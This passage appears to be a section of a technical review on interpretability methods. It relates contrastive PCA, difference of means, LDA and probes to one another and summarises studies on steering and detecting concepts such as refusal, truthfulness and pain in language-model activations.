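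## How are contrastive PCA, difference of means and probes related?

Difference of means, linear probes and contrastive PCA can all use the same two sets of activations, and under certain conditions they find the same direction. Those conditions determine what prompts each method needs and help explain why a direction that is good for monitoring may be poor for steering.

### Which average to subtract

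Suppose the target and background activations differ only by a shift δ, the difference of their means, so both datasets have the same covariance Σ around their own means.

Standard contrastive PCA centres each dataset on its own mean. Both covariance matrices are then Σ, and

A − αB = (1 − α)Σ

Since δ has dropped out, no value of α can recover it. If α is below 1, the method returns the top principal component of Σ, which is the direction of greatest nuisance variation. If α is above 1, it returns the direction with the least variance. The ratio method can't recover δ either, because the ratio is 1 in every direction.

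Now suppose the researcher subtracts the background mean from both datasets. The target points then spread around δ instead of around zero, so

A = Σ + δδᵀ and B = Σ

At α = 1, subtraction leaves only δδᵀ. Its one eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue is δ, so contrastive PCA gives the same direction as the difference of means. (An eigenvector has no preferred sign, so the software may return −δ, and the researcher has to check which way the concept increases.) The ratio becomes

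R(v) = 1 + (vᵀδ)² / vᵀΣv

which is largest when v is proportional to Σ⁻¹δ, the LDA direction. The resemblance is no accident. Carilli and colleagues point out that LDA also maximises a ratio of this form, with the variation between classes on top and the variation within classes underneath.

*Steering Awareness* (2025) lists PCA on concept activations centred on a baseline as one way to extract a concept direction. This corresponds to background-mean centring with α = 0, so it doesn't remove the nuisance variation in Σ.

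### Between difference of means and LDA

With background-mean centring and α above 1, the top eigenvector satisfies

(δδᵀ − (α − 1)Σ)v = λv

where λ is the top eigenvalue. Because δᵀv is just a number, we can rearrange this to get

v ∝ ((α − 1)Σ + λI)⁻¹δ

Dividing the matrix by α − 1 does not change the direction, so v is also proportional to (Σ + μI)⁻¹δ, with μ = λ/(α − 1). This is LDA with the kind of regularisation that Carilli and colleagues recommend for the ratio method. As α rises from 1 to 1 + δᵀΣ⁻¹δ, μ falls from infinity to zero and the direction moves from δ to Σ⁻¹δ. This final value of α is also the largest ratio, as Wang, Chen and Giannakis's result implies.

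For example, suppose activations vary along a topic axis and a concept axis. Within each dataset, the two are uncorrelated, with variance 100 for topic and 1 for the concept, so Σ = diag(100, 1). The target's mean is 3 higher than the background's on the topic axis and 2 higher on the concept axis, so δ = (3, 2). The table shows how close each method's direction is to the concept axis.

| Method, with background-mean centring | Direction (topic, concept) | Cosine with the concept axis |
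|---|---|---|
| PCA on the target (α = 0) | (1.00, 0.06) | 0.06 |
| Difference of means (α = 1) | (0.83, 0.55) | 0.55 |
| Contrastive PCA, α = 1.1 | (0.56, 0.83) | 0.83 |
| Contrastive PCA, α = 1.5 | (0.13, 0.99) | 0.99 |
| LDA or ratio method (α = 5.09) | (0.01, 1.00) | above 0.999 |

LDA does well here only because the nuisance has a high variance. LDA divides each axis's shift by that axis's variance, whatever the axis represents. If we swap the two variances, LDA gives (3, 0.02), whose cosine with the concept axis is 0.007. The difference of means still has a cosine of 0.55, because it ignores variance.

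Near-constant axes also distort LDA's direction. If we return to the original variances and add a third axis with variance 0.01 and a shift of only 0.1, LDA gives that axis a weight of 10, compared with 2 for the concept, and the cosine falls to 0.20. Adding 0.1 to each variance raises the cosine to 0.89.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* notes that LDA and difference of means give the same direction when the classes have equal covariances that are spherical (the same variance in every direction). Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, prove that the two directions stay strongly aligned if the variances, after regularisation, are not too unequal. Activations in real models don't seem to meet this condition. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the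 Same Directions*, computed regularised LDA directions for three models and found that the directions suited to detection had a cosine of only 0.25–0.46 with the difference of means.

### What has to vary within the target

Own-mean centring loses δ, but it can still find a concept that varies within the target. Suppose a model refuses a fraction p of the target prompts and none of the background prompts. Let d be the difference between the mean activations for refused and answered prompts, and suppose the covariance is otherwise Σ everywhere. With own-mean centring,

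A = Σ + p(1 − p)ddᵀ and B = Σ

At α = 1, contrastive PCA now returns d, the difference of means between refused and answered prompts, without using labels for which prompts the model refused. The ratio method returns Σ⁻¹d.

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 if the model refuses half the target prompts, 0.09 if it refuses 90% and about 0.01 if it refuses 99%. If it refuses all of them, the factor and the signal are both zero. The target should therefore contain roughly equal numbers of refused and answered prompts. In datasets built for a difference of means, the concept is usually present throughout one set and absent from the other, so they are a poor choice for standard contrastive PCA.

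Even with a well-matched background, d may not be a clean refusal direction. Suppose the model refuses half the target prompts, and the refused ones also tend to be about weapons, so that d = (3, 2) on the topic and concept axes. The target's topic variance is 100 + 9/4 = 102.25. If the background prompts have the same topic variance, contrastive PCA at α = 1 subtracts all of it. But topic and refusal also have a covariance of 1.5 in the target, and this remains because the two are uncorrelated in the background. The cosine with the concept axis therefore rises only from 0.55 for d to 0.81 for the top contrastive component. To remove the remaining topic component at α = 1, the researcher would have to balance topics between the refused and answered target prompts, or find a background with the same correlation.

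As Pham and colleagues emphasise, difference of means misses any direction v along which the classes differ only in spread. The diabetic and healthy cells may have differed in this way. Contrastive PCA can find such a direction, but it would be awkward to use in a language model. If the concept pushes some activations up along v and others down, a detector has to respond to large scores of either sign, and adding a fixed multiple of v has no consistent meaning.

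### PCA on differences between activations

Some researchers subtract activations from one another first and then run PCA on the differences. This sounds like a way to remove shared variation, but whether it does depends on the pairing. If x comes from the target, y comes from the background, and the two are independent, then

covariance of (x − y) = A + B

The variances of the two datasets add in the differences, so in the example the topic variance is 100 in each dataset and 200 in the differences. Carilli and colleagues make this objection to "differential" versions of PCA in genomics, saying these methods become the opposite of differential.

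With true pairs, such as two versions of the same prompt, the formula has two more terms:

covariance of (x − y) = A + B − C − Cᵀ

where C is the covariance between the members of a pair. If their topic scores have a correlation of 0.99, the topic variance of the differences is 200 × (1 − 0.99) = 2. If the scores are identical, it is zero. Careful pairing can therefore remove nuisance variation without a separate background dataset.

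However, PCA normally centres the differences, which can remove the concept as well. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) considers an ideal case in which each positive example equals its negative partner plus a fixed vector. Every difference then equals that vector, so centring leaves no variance from which PCA could find a direction. The average of the differences recovers the vector exactly. PCA could also recover its direction if the researcher skipped the centring or reversed the sign of a random half of the differences.

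*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts, includes a method that pairs examples at random, whether or not they contain the concept. It scales the difference within each pair to length one and runs PCA on the results. Without the scaling, the differences would have twice the covariance of the pooled data, so the method would give the same direction as ordinary PCA.

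### Filters and patterns

The best direction for reading a signal often differs from the direction along which the signal moves the data. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues call the first a filter and the second a pattern in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013). They wanted to stop researchers from treating a classifier's weights as a map of where in the brain a signal comes from.

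In their simplest example, channel 1 records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and channel 2 records only the heartbeat. Subtracting channel 2 from channel 1 gives the signal exactly, so the best filter is (1, −1). But when the signal rises by 1, channel 1 also rises by 1 and channel 2 stays the same, so the pattern is (1, 0). The filter gives channel 2 a large weight to cancel the heartbeat, even though that channel contains none of the signal.

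Steering a language model with a filter could change a nuisance along with the concept. In the example, adding the pattern (1, 0) to the data raises the signal by 1 and leaves the heartbeat unchanged. Adding the filter (1, −1) raises channel 1 by 1 and lowers channel 2 by 1, the same change as raising the signal by 2 and lowering the heartbeat by 1.

Haufe and colleagues prove that a filter w has a pattern proportional to Σₓw, where Σₓ is the covariance of the data. Each entry of the pattern is the covariance between one coordinate and the filter's output. For LDA,

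ΣΣ⁻¹δ = δ

so the pattern of the LDA filter is the difference of means. This uses the covariance within classes. Sadeghi and Becker show that using the covariance of all the data changes only the length of the result.

In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, two classes have means of (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so only the first channel differs between them on average. The noise in the two channels is correlated, and LDA learns a filter proportional to (1, 2), which gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. The filter's output has a correlation of 0.92 with the class, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone. Converting the filter into a pattern gives (1, 0) again.

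*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) makes the same distinction for concept directions in neural networks. In a toy experiment, multiplying the coordinate that carried the concept by 1,000 caused a logistic regression classifier to shrink that coordinate's weight proportionally. The filter therefore rotated away from the concept direction, while the pattern still pointed along it.

Converting the filter to a pattern also brings back any confound in δ. In the topic-and-concept example, the LDA filter has a cosine above 0.999 with the concept axis, but its pattern is the original difference of means, (3, 2), which has a cosine of 0.55 with that axis. The pattern correctly describes how the two datasets differ, since they differ in topic as well as in the concept. Haufe and colleagues say that a pattern can be no better than the decomposition it comes from.

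Trust in the difference of means should therefore depend on whether the nuisance is balanced across the two classes. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) consider a truth direction that overlaps with another feature's direction, and assume that this feature varies independently of whether a statement is true. The feature then averages out, so the difference of means is the truth direction. A logistic regression probe instead tilts away from the truth direction to reduce interference from the feature. They recommend the same tilt, in the form of LDA, only for classifying new data from the same distribution.

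### Do good detectors steer badly?

Two comparisons from 2025 suggest that they often do. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts from an automatically labelled list on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They measured detection by AUROC. For steering, another language model gave each reply three scores from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. They combined these scores with a harmonic mean, so failing badly on any one gives a low result.

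Im and Li steered a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model towards seven behaviours, including refusal, wealth-seeking and corrigibility (accepting correction by humans). They used multiple-choice questions with two options, so guessing would give about 50% accuracy. The last column of the table shows the average accuracy across the seven behaviours.

| Direction | Wu and colleagues: detection | Wu and colleagues: steering | Im and Li: steering |
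|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 | 75% |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 | 57% |
| PCA on differences | 0.712 | 0.127 | 53% |
| PCA on activations | 0.652 | 0.105 | 53% |

In the tests by Wu and colleagues, probes detected concepts as well as the difference of means did but scored less than half as high at steering. PCA was worse than both at detection and about as bad as the probes at steering. In Im and Li's tests, the difference of means again steered best by a wide margin, but the probe came second, slightly ahead of the two PCA methods. For refusal, the difference of means reached 90%, the probe 80% and the two PCA methods 64% and 66%.

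Features of both studies limit how far this generalises. In Im and Li's data, the two examples in each pair share a question and differ only in the answer. This cancels most nuisance variation, which is close to the ideal case for a difference of means. They also prove that the difference of means is the "optimal" steering vector, in the sense that it minimises the average squared distance between each shifted negative example and its positive partner. The theorem does not cover how the model behaves after the shift.

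In the other study, GPT-4o mini wrote the positive training examples and the Gemma model wrote the negative ones, so the directions could have picked up differences in writing style. A word-counting classifier reached a detection score of 0.914, so much of the task did not require activations. No direction steered well in absolute terms, since asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894.

PCA on activations seems to have performed poorly because the concept did not vary in the data. Wu and colleagues ran it only on examples that contained the concept, centred on their own mean. But using all the examples, including those without the concept, made no significant difference, so other variation was probably larger than the variation from the concept anyway. PCA can work when the concept varies a lot. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) found that a PCA direction reliably changed the language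 in which several models replied. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Im and Li tested a method that subtracts or divides by the covariance of a background dataset.

Sadeghi and Becker came closer to such a test. They computed (Σ + μI)⁻¹δ for Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, using 13 values of μ from 0.001 to 1,000 times the average within-class variance. Contrastive PCA gives directions of this form when the data are centred on the background mean and the covariances are equal, but they did not run it. They had to scale μ to the average variance because that average was about 0.01 in Llama and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma.

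Strong steering can change a model's behaviour just by disrupting the model. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compared all the directions for truthfulness and sentiment at strengths that changed the model's next-token predictions on neutral Wikipedia sentences by the same small amount.

Detection was best when μ was near the average variance. The AUROC was then 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 for the difference of means. Steering was best when μ was 10 to 316 times the average variance, which gives directions closer to δ. In the topic-and-concept example, μ equals the average variance when α is about 1.14 and ten times the average when α is about 1.02. If real activations behaved similarly, a small change in α could determine whether contrastive PCA gives a better detector or a better steering direction.

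For truthfulness, the direction with μ equal to the average variance had only 21–64% of the steering effect of the difference of means. Geometry explains much of this gap. If only the part of the push along δ changes the behaviour, then most of a push along a direction with a low cosine to δ has no effect on it. Sadeghi and Becker could push only 1.3–1.5 times as hard along such directions before reaching the limit on side effects, which was not enough to compensate. A prediction based on this reasoning closely matched the shape of the steering curves, with correlations of 0.91–1.00.

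The difference of means was not always the best steering direction. For sentiment, intermediate directions had 27–56% more effect, but when Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for detection and steering, a clear gain remained only in Qwen. For truthfulness with matched texts, the direction with μ equal to the average variance steered Gemma 30% better than the difference of means, mainly because the difference of means had become much weaker. The more reliable result is that the best steering direction was at least as close to δ as the best detection direction was in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

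Other recent results mostly agree. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studies conflicts between instructions. LDA separated the activations best, but steering along its direction scored only 0.156, compared with 0.132 without steering. Steering with the average of four probes, each trained on one kind of conflict, scored 0.530. So probe directions can steer well, perhaps because averaging cancels irrelevant features specific to one kind of conflict. Someone also has to read the outputs, because one setting scored 0.276 even though 98.3% of its replies were repetition loops.

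*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to directions with a large influence on later parts of the network. The median improvement in steering ranged from 17% for Llama to 118% for Gemma, while median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. The restricted probes often steered about as well as a difference of means. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) moved gradually from filter to pattern on Waterbirds, an image dataset in which the type of bird tends to match the scenery, and its results improved steadily as it did so.

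A good steering direction can also be a poor detector. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) trained constant shifts in Gemma 2 2B's activations for the same 500 concepts. The shifts steered the model almost as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, but detected the concepts with an AUROC of 0.571, where 0.5 is chance.

### When the label describes the prompt

A difference of means is already a pattern, but it can still fail at steering if its labels describe something other than the behaviour. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre et al., 2026) asked Gemma 2 2B about real entities and invented ones ("What is the capital of Norlandia?"). The aim was to get the model to decline questions about invented entities instead of making up answers.

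A linear probe and the difference of means both separated the two kinds of question perfectly from layer 5 onwards. But adding the difference of means to the activations made the model decline less often and invent more. The tokens this direction promoted had no clear theme, and Galeone and colleagues think it captured the structure of the prompts.

Galeone and colleagues also built two directions from the model's output weights, using words that replies tend to begin with. The detection direction contrasts cautious openings with confident ones, and the refusal direction contrasts refusals with compliant replies. The cosine between the two directions was 0.12 and stayed between 0.12 and 0.20 across four models. They treat this as a small but real alignment, because random directions would have a cosine of about 0.02.

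The overlap between their word lists may explain it. Both directions add "I" and subtract "The", while "It" has opposite signs in the two. If all the words' vectors had the same length and were unrelated to each other, this overlap alone would give a cosine of 0.11. The cosine between the refusal direction and the difference of means, which does not depend on chosen words, was −0.06.

Steering with the detection direction reduced made-up answers from about 70% to 40%. Rotating that direction by 15° towards the refusal direction worked better on questions about fictional but plausible-sounding subjects, such as "the Treaty of Valmora", raising the share of these questions that the model declined to answer from 13% to 60%.

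The results were better for output format. Gemma wrapped every JSON reply in code fences, and a single direction, taken from the output weights for a curly bracket and a code fence, could both detect the fences and remove them every time. Yet a direction calculated from activations with and without fences was nearly perpendicular to it. Galeone and colleagues conclude that the angle between a detection direction and a steering direction does not predict whether a behaviour is steerable, so the only way to find out is to steer the model and check its output.

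## What happened when contrastive methods were tried on language-model activations?

Neither Wu and colleagues nor Im and Li used a background dataset when comparing steering directions, but a few other studies have. These studies remove different things: the scatter of other concepts, the main components of neutral text, the variation between paraphrases, or a matched partner for each prompt. None of them looked for a direction for strategic deception or evaluation awareness, and the only one that tried to make models refuse averaged that result with results from other tasks.

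### Contrastive Covariance Steering

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) is the closest adaptation of contrastive PCA to steering. Its method, Contrastive Covariance Steering, needs a class of text for each of several concepts. To find a direction for anger, it uses angry text as the target class and texts that express other emotions as the other classes.

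1. Average the activations over the tokens of each text, then over the texts in each class c, to get the class mean μ_c. The average of the class means is the grand mean μ_G.
2. Subtract μ_G from every activation. The shift of class c is δ_c = μ_c − μ_G.
3. Compute the scatter of each class about the grand mean, S_c = Σ_c + δ_cδ_cᵀ, where Σ_c is the covariance within the class.
4. For the target class t, compute A_t = S_t − r × (the average S_c of the other classes). Keep the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues as the columns of a matrix W.
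5. Project the target's shift onto these eigenvectors, v = WWᵀδ_t, and steer with v.

Step 4 is contrastive PCA with r in the role of α. Subtracting the same centre from every class keeps the shift between classes in the data. In step 5, the eigenvectors only determine which parts of the mean shift to keep, so the method refines the difference of means.

This can help in the topic-and-concept example, where the variances were 100 for topic and 1 for the concept, and the target's shift of (3, 2) had a cosine of 0.55 with the concept axis. Suppose there are many other classes, all without the concept but with topic shifts of about 3 in either direction. Their average scatter along the topic axis is then 100 + 9 = 109, the same as the target's. With k = 1, the cosine rises to 0.81 at r = 1 and 0.94 at r = 1.1. With k = 2, the projection keeps both axes, so the cosine stays at 0.55.

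The number of classes also affects how much of the target's shift cancels. With two classes, the grand mean lies halfway between them, so their shifts are equal and opposite and δδᵀ is the same for both. The δδᵀ terms therefore cancel at r = 1, leaving Σ_t minus the other class's covariance, which is ordinary contrastive PCA with each dataset centred on its own mean. With more classes, much less cancels, because the shifts add up to zero and the other classes share the opposite shift between them. With seven classes, the subtraction can remove as little as 1/36 of the target's δδᵀ term.

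This probably helps explain an experiment in which Xenos and colleagues varied the number of extra concepts in the background for 20 target concepts. Adding five or ten extra concepts to a single concept-free class clearly improved steering. The score was 0.811 with ten and 0.814 with 20, but fell with 50.

### Steering results

Xenos and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on four kinds of task. AxBench, the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, asks for replies that bring in an unrelated concept, such as fishing. The others cover the "Big Five" personality traits, seven emotions, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models to repeat common misconceptions. These are the scores for Gemma:

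| Method | AxBench (0–2) | TruthfulQA (0–100) | Personality (0–100) | Emotion (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.17 | 79.5 | 60.7 | 23.2 |
| Asking in the prompt | **1.03** | 71.9 | 70.4 | 76.7 |
| Difference of means | 0.48 | 84.8 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| PCA on the target class | 0.53 | 85.7 | 72.7 | 77.5 |
| Contrastive Covariance Steering, k = 32 and r = 1 | 0.70 | 89.3 | 76.5 | 88.7 |
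| Contrastive Covariance Steering, tuned | 0.84 | **92.2** | **82.4** | **89.4** |

The tuned method beat all six other steering methods in all 12 combinations of model and task, though its lead on the personality task in Llama was only 83.1 to 82.9. On AxBench it scored 75–151% higher than the difference of means. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than the tuned method on AxBench in all three models, but worse on the other tasks.

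Most of the gain on AxBench came from the projection. Adding it to an ordinary difference of means raised the score by 0.28–0.36, compared with 0.36–0.47 for the full method. Adding it to the shift from the grand mean raised the score by 0.17–0.19.

Some of the method's lead on AxBench depends on accepting lower-quality text. With no minimum for quality, its average score was 404% above that of the unsteered models, compared with 198% for the next-best method. When Xenos and colleagues required at least 1.5 out of 2 for both fluency and following the instruction, the figures were 184% and 138%, on the 32 of 50 concepts for which every method could meet that minimum. With a minimum of 1.6, they were 91% and 87%, on 11 concepts. Nevertheless, in a blind study where 23 people scored 296 replies, the method won 58–67% of its comparisons with each alternative.

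It also stayed effective in long conversations. Over 20 turns with Qwen, the share of replies that were both fluent and on the concept fell from 93% to 80%. With the difference of means, that share fell from 36% to 10% as the model began to repeat itself. With a system prompt, it fell from 91% to 71%.

TruthfulQA is the closest of these tasks to deception, but a model can repeat a misconception without trying to mislead anyone. The score also multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones, so a model can raise its score by declining fewer questions. When asked who really collects baby teeth from under a pillow, unsteered Qwen replied "I have no comment", which counts as true but uninformative. The steered model explained that the tooth fairy is a myth, which scores better but is no more honest.

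### A planted topic

Xenos and colleagues deliberately added nuisance variation to test whether the method removes it, since higher steering scores do not show this. They took ten AxBench concepts and sorted the instructions into five topic groups by their activations. They built two training sets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single topic.

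With the skewed set, the score for the unprojected shift from the grand mean fell from 0.565 to 0.306, and its cosine with the planted topic direction was 0.849. Contrastive Covariance Steering scored 0.543, or 88% of its score with the natural mix, and its cosine with the topic direction was 0.071. Removing the topic direction using topic labels gave 0.583. The projection achieved about 86% of that improvement over the unprojected shift without using labels.

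This is the best direct evidence that background subtraction can remove a confound from a steering direction, but the test favoured the method in two ways. First, Xenos and colleagues defined the topics by clustering activations, which guarantees that they are well separated in activation space, and a difference in wording or format might not be. Second, the confound could be detected using other classes. A confound present only in the target class, such as a style peculiar to one collection of prompts, would survive the subtraction, as it did in the studies of gene activity.

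### Tuning by results

Biologists had no reliable way to choose α because they rarely knew the right answer. With steering, researchers can instead try each setting and score the model's replies. Xenos and colleagues chose k and r separately for each concept and model by cross-validation on the evaluation prompts. Another language model judged the replies for every task except TruthfulQA, which has its own trained judges.

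The chosen values of r, which sets the amount of subtraction, ranged from 0 to 300. The value was 10 for "dates in programming" in Gemma, 300 for "specific names", and 0 for five of the 21 combinations of emotion and model. At r = 0, the other classes do not affect the choice of eigenvectors, although they still affect the grand mean.

A fixed setting of k = 32 and r = 1 still beat every rival in 10 of the 12 combinations, so tuning does not explain the whole advantage. On AxBench, tuning added 0.14–0.19. Most of the rivals had only their steering strength to tune, and Xenos and colleagues chose the strength that gave each method its best score.

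For refusal, one could tune r in the same way by counting refusals. Tuning would be harder for evaluation awareness, because the model may recognise a test without mentioning it, leaving the judge nothing to score. The results also don't measure how well the directions detect a concept. Xenos and colleagues suggest the directions could be used for monitoring but say that their reliability for this needs a separate evaluation.

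### Spectral editing and conceptors

Other steering methods use covariance without subtracting a background from a target. Spectral editing computes the covariance of a model's activations with those from desirable examples and with those from undesirable ones. It then projects the model's activations to keep the directions aligned with the desirable examples and remove those aligned with the undesirable ones. Xenos and colleagues tested it as a baseline, and it hardly changed the models' behaviour, though its developers might have set it up differently. In Gemma it scored 0.24 on AxBench and 79.7 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.17 and 79.5 without steering.

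Conceptors represent a concept as a soft subspace. If R is the matrix of average products between the coordinates of a concept's activations, its conceptor is

C = R(R + cI)⁻¹

where c is a positive number. Multiplying an activation by C shrinks each principal direction by a factor of variance/(variance + c). With c = 1, a direction with variance 100 keeps 99% of its length, and one with variance 1 keeps half. A conceptor therefore preserves whatever varies most in the concept's examples, including topic. The complement I − C does the opposite. Computed from background text, it would shrink the main background directions and leave the minor ones nearly intact.

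### Removing the main components of neutral text

Neutral-component projection makes the same correction with a sharp cutoff. The researcher computes a difference of means δ, runs PCA on text that lacks the concept, and takes the top components u₁, …, u_m that together explain half the variance of that text. The corrected direction is

v = δ − Σ (uᵢᵀδ)uᵢ

scaled to length one.

*The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) used this step to look for a representation of pain in 25 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. It follows a 2026 Anthropic study of emotion concepts. According to *Reading Between The Lines* (Vetticaden, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), the Anthropic study found directions for emotions and showed that they can influence what a model writes.

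The pain dataset had 200 sentences. Half the categories described pain, including grief and humiliation. The others were controls that each shared something with pain: fear, anger or disgust, bad events, harmless bodily sensations, and neutral statements. Tagliabue and colleagues subtracted the average of the controls from the average of the pain sentences, then removed the components that explained half the variance of the controls.

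On held-out natural-language sentences, the resulting directions distinguished pain from the controls with an AUROC of 0.91–1.00. A harder test used sentences about people who are injured but feel no pain. These scored well below the pain sentences in every model but above the other controls, so the direction still partly responds to injury as well as pain. These results are all for the corrected direction, so they do not show how much the correction helped.

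Neutral-component projection resembles contrastive PCA with a very large α, since both exclude directions where the background varies. But a very large α excludes every such direction, however slight the variation, while the projection completely removes only the few with the most variance and leaves the rest unchanged. This keeps the near-constant axis from dominating the result. Suppose the difference of means is (3, 2, 0.1) on the topic, concept and near-constant axes, with variances of 100, 1 and 0.01. The topic axis explains 99% of the variance, so the projection removes it and leaves (0, 2, 0.1), whose cosine with the concept axis is above 0.99, compared with 0.20 for LDA on the same numbers.

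The projection may remove the concept itself if the concept lies along a main component of the neutral text. If we swap the variances of topic and concept, the projection deletes the concept and keeps the topic. The 50% threshold is also arbitrary. If a single component held 60% of the variance, the procedure would remove only that component.

The choice of text matters at least as much. Everyday sentences vary little in how alarming their vocabulary is, so removing their main components from a refusal direction would probably leave the influence of alarming vocabulary in it. Controls like those in the pain study are better suited because they vary in the properties that someone might confuse with the concept.

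### Paraphrases as a background

Phrasing is a particular worry for safety directions because Wang and colleagues found that it strongly influenced probes for malicious prompts. In *Invariant Features in Language Models*, Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026) used variation in phrasing as the background. They matched each anchor sentence, such as "What is the official language of France?", with 20 paraphrases and 20 sentences that had a different meaning. Half of the sentences with a different meaning were close to the original ("What is the national currency of France?") and half were on another subject.

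They subtracted the anchor's activation from each variant's. The differences for variants with changed meanings formed the target, and those for paraphrases formed the background. After adding a small multiple of the identity matrix to the background, they used the ratio method to find directions along which activations changed much more with meaning than with wording.

They compared it with PCA and contrastive PCA by "nuisance energy". This takes the difference between the average activations of two groups with different meanings, and measures the share of its squared length that lies outside the subspace a method has found:

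| Layer of LLaMA | PCA | Contrastive PCA | Ratio method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.2% | 3.2% | 0.25% |
| 4 | 55.8% | 6.8% | 0.50% |
| 8 | 88.5% | 6.9% | 0.85% |
| 12 | 95.7% | 5.9% | 0.53% |
| 16 | 96.9% | 1.5% | 0.47% |

Both contrastive methods captured at least 93% of the difference in meaning, while PCA missed more than half of it. The ratio method did best at every layer, but it beat contrastive PCA by much less than either method beat PCA.

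Nuisance energy is a poor name for this measure, because the score improves when a method captures meaning but does not worsen when the method also keeps wording. A subspace that contained the whole activation space would score zero.

The PCA figures also need some caution. Dasgupta and colleagues report 52% and 59% for layers 8 and 12 in another comparison on LLaMA. They used half the variants of each anchor to find directions, ten paraphrases and ten changed meanings. The differences between an anchor and these 20 variants span at most 20 dimensions. If PCA had used the same variants and kept 32 directions, as the study does elsewhere, it would have covered everything the ratio method could find. The comparison presumably kept fewer directions or pooled several anchors.

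Another experiment tested whether the subspace excludes wording. Dasgupta and colleagues replaced the part of an activation inside the ratio method's subspace with the same part from another sentence, then measured how much the next-token probabilities changed (the KL divergence, which is zero if nothing changes). In Llama 3 8B, the change was 0.040 when the other sentence was a paraphrase and 0.360 when it had a different meaning, so the subspace mainly reflects meaning. The part outside the subspace contained more than wording. Swapping it changed the predictions by 0.138 with a paraphrase and 0.114 with a different meaning.

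They also used the subspaces to identify which language model a set of activations came from. Accuracy averaged 95% for the ratio method, 89% for contrastive PCA and 86% for PCA. This ranking agrees with the other one, although identifying a model is very different from identifying what it is doing.

A safety researcher could borrow only the background from this design, using paraphrases of prompts that a model refuses. The paraphrases would show how activations vary with wording while the model still refuses, as long as the researcher checks that it refuses each one. But Dasgupta and colleagues fitted a separate subspace around each anchor, so their results do not show that a single direction would work across many prompts.

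### Subtracting a matched prompt

A background can also be a set of partners, one for each prompt. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) gave the model an instruction and some examples, followed by a question and the first few words of an answer, which in one case stopped just before the model would write "dog". The partner was the same question and opening words without the instruction or examples. Subtracting the partner's activation from the full prompt's removes whatever the question, the chat format and the opening words contribute.

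Ye and colleagues tested four kinds of steering, which made models mention a thing, adopt a style, refuse, or write readable nonsense. They scored each method by the share of replies that showed the behaviour and remained readable, averaged over the four kinds. In Gemma 2 9B, steering with the average activation from examples of the desired behaviour scored 0.29. Subtracting the average from ordinary negative examples raised the score to 0.60, and using negative examples matched to the positive ones raised it to 0.86. The order was the same in Llama and Qwen, and when they replaced the averages with PCA on the differences. They liken this use of PCA to contrastive PCA, but it has no separate background covariance to subtract.

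The token position of the activations also mattered. With the same steering procedure, activations from the last token of the prompt gave an average success rate of 0.48, while activations averaged over a finished answer that displayed the behaviour gave 0.20. A background dataset cannot restore a signal that is weak at the chosen tokens, so a search for a refusal direction should probably start just before the reply. All these scores use the best layer and steering strength for each method, so they are higher than settings fixed in advance would give.

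### Contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search is an older method that looks for truth using pairs without labels. Each pair consists of a statement and its denial, such as "Is grass green? Yes" and "Is grass green? No". We need not know which is true, only that exactly one of them is. The method trains a probe p(x), which gives a probability between 0 and 1, to minimise

[p(x⁺) + p(x⁻) − 1]² + (a penalty for probabilities far from 0 and 1)

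where x⁺ and x⁻ are the activations for the two members of a pair. The square is the consistency term, because the two probabilities should add up to 1. The penalty is the confidence term, which is supposed to stop the probe from answering 0.5 every time.

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, found that the confidence term does more than prevent trivial answers of 0.5. They trained probes on Llama 2 7B with each term removed in turn, on five datasets where the full method worked well. Accuracy was 81–100% without the consistency term, but only 60–70% without the confidence term. When they removed the confidence term but ruled out the trivial ways of answering 0.5, accuracy was still only 58–74%.

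The explanation is a version of the near-constant axis problem. Along a direction where activations hardly vary, both scores are close to zero, so both probabilities are close to 0.5 and add up to about 1 whatever the statement. The confidence term avoids such directions by favouring high variance, so it can miss a concept that varies little.

Schouten and Bloem instead ask for consistency relative to variance. Let a and b be the scores of x⁺ and x⁻ along a direction, after centring. They look for the direction where the differences between partners vary more than the activations themselves:

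Σ(a − b)² − Σ(a² + b²) = −2Σab

Using differences gives −2Σab, where a and b are the two partners' scores on an axis. This is largest when partners have large scores of opposite sign. For example, a pair that scores 2 and −2 on the truth axis and 5 and 5 on the topic axis contributes +8 for truth and −50 for topic. Using sums instead gives +2Σab, which produces the same directions in reverse order.

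The solution comes from an eigenvalue problem, so the method needs no random starting point. The method is equivalent to contrastive PCA with the paired differences as the target, the separate activations as the background, and α = 2, since each pair provides two activations but only one difference. Schouten and Bloem also tried the ratio Σ(a − b)²/Σ(a² + b²), which ranges from 0, when the two activations in each pair have equal scores, to 2, when their scores are opposite.

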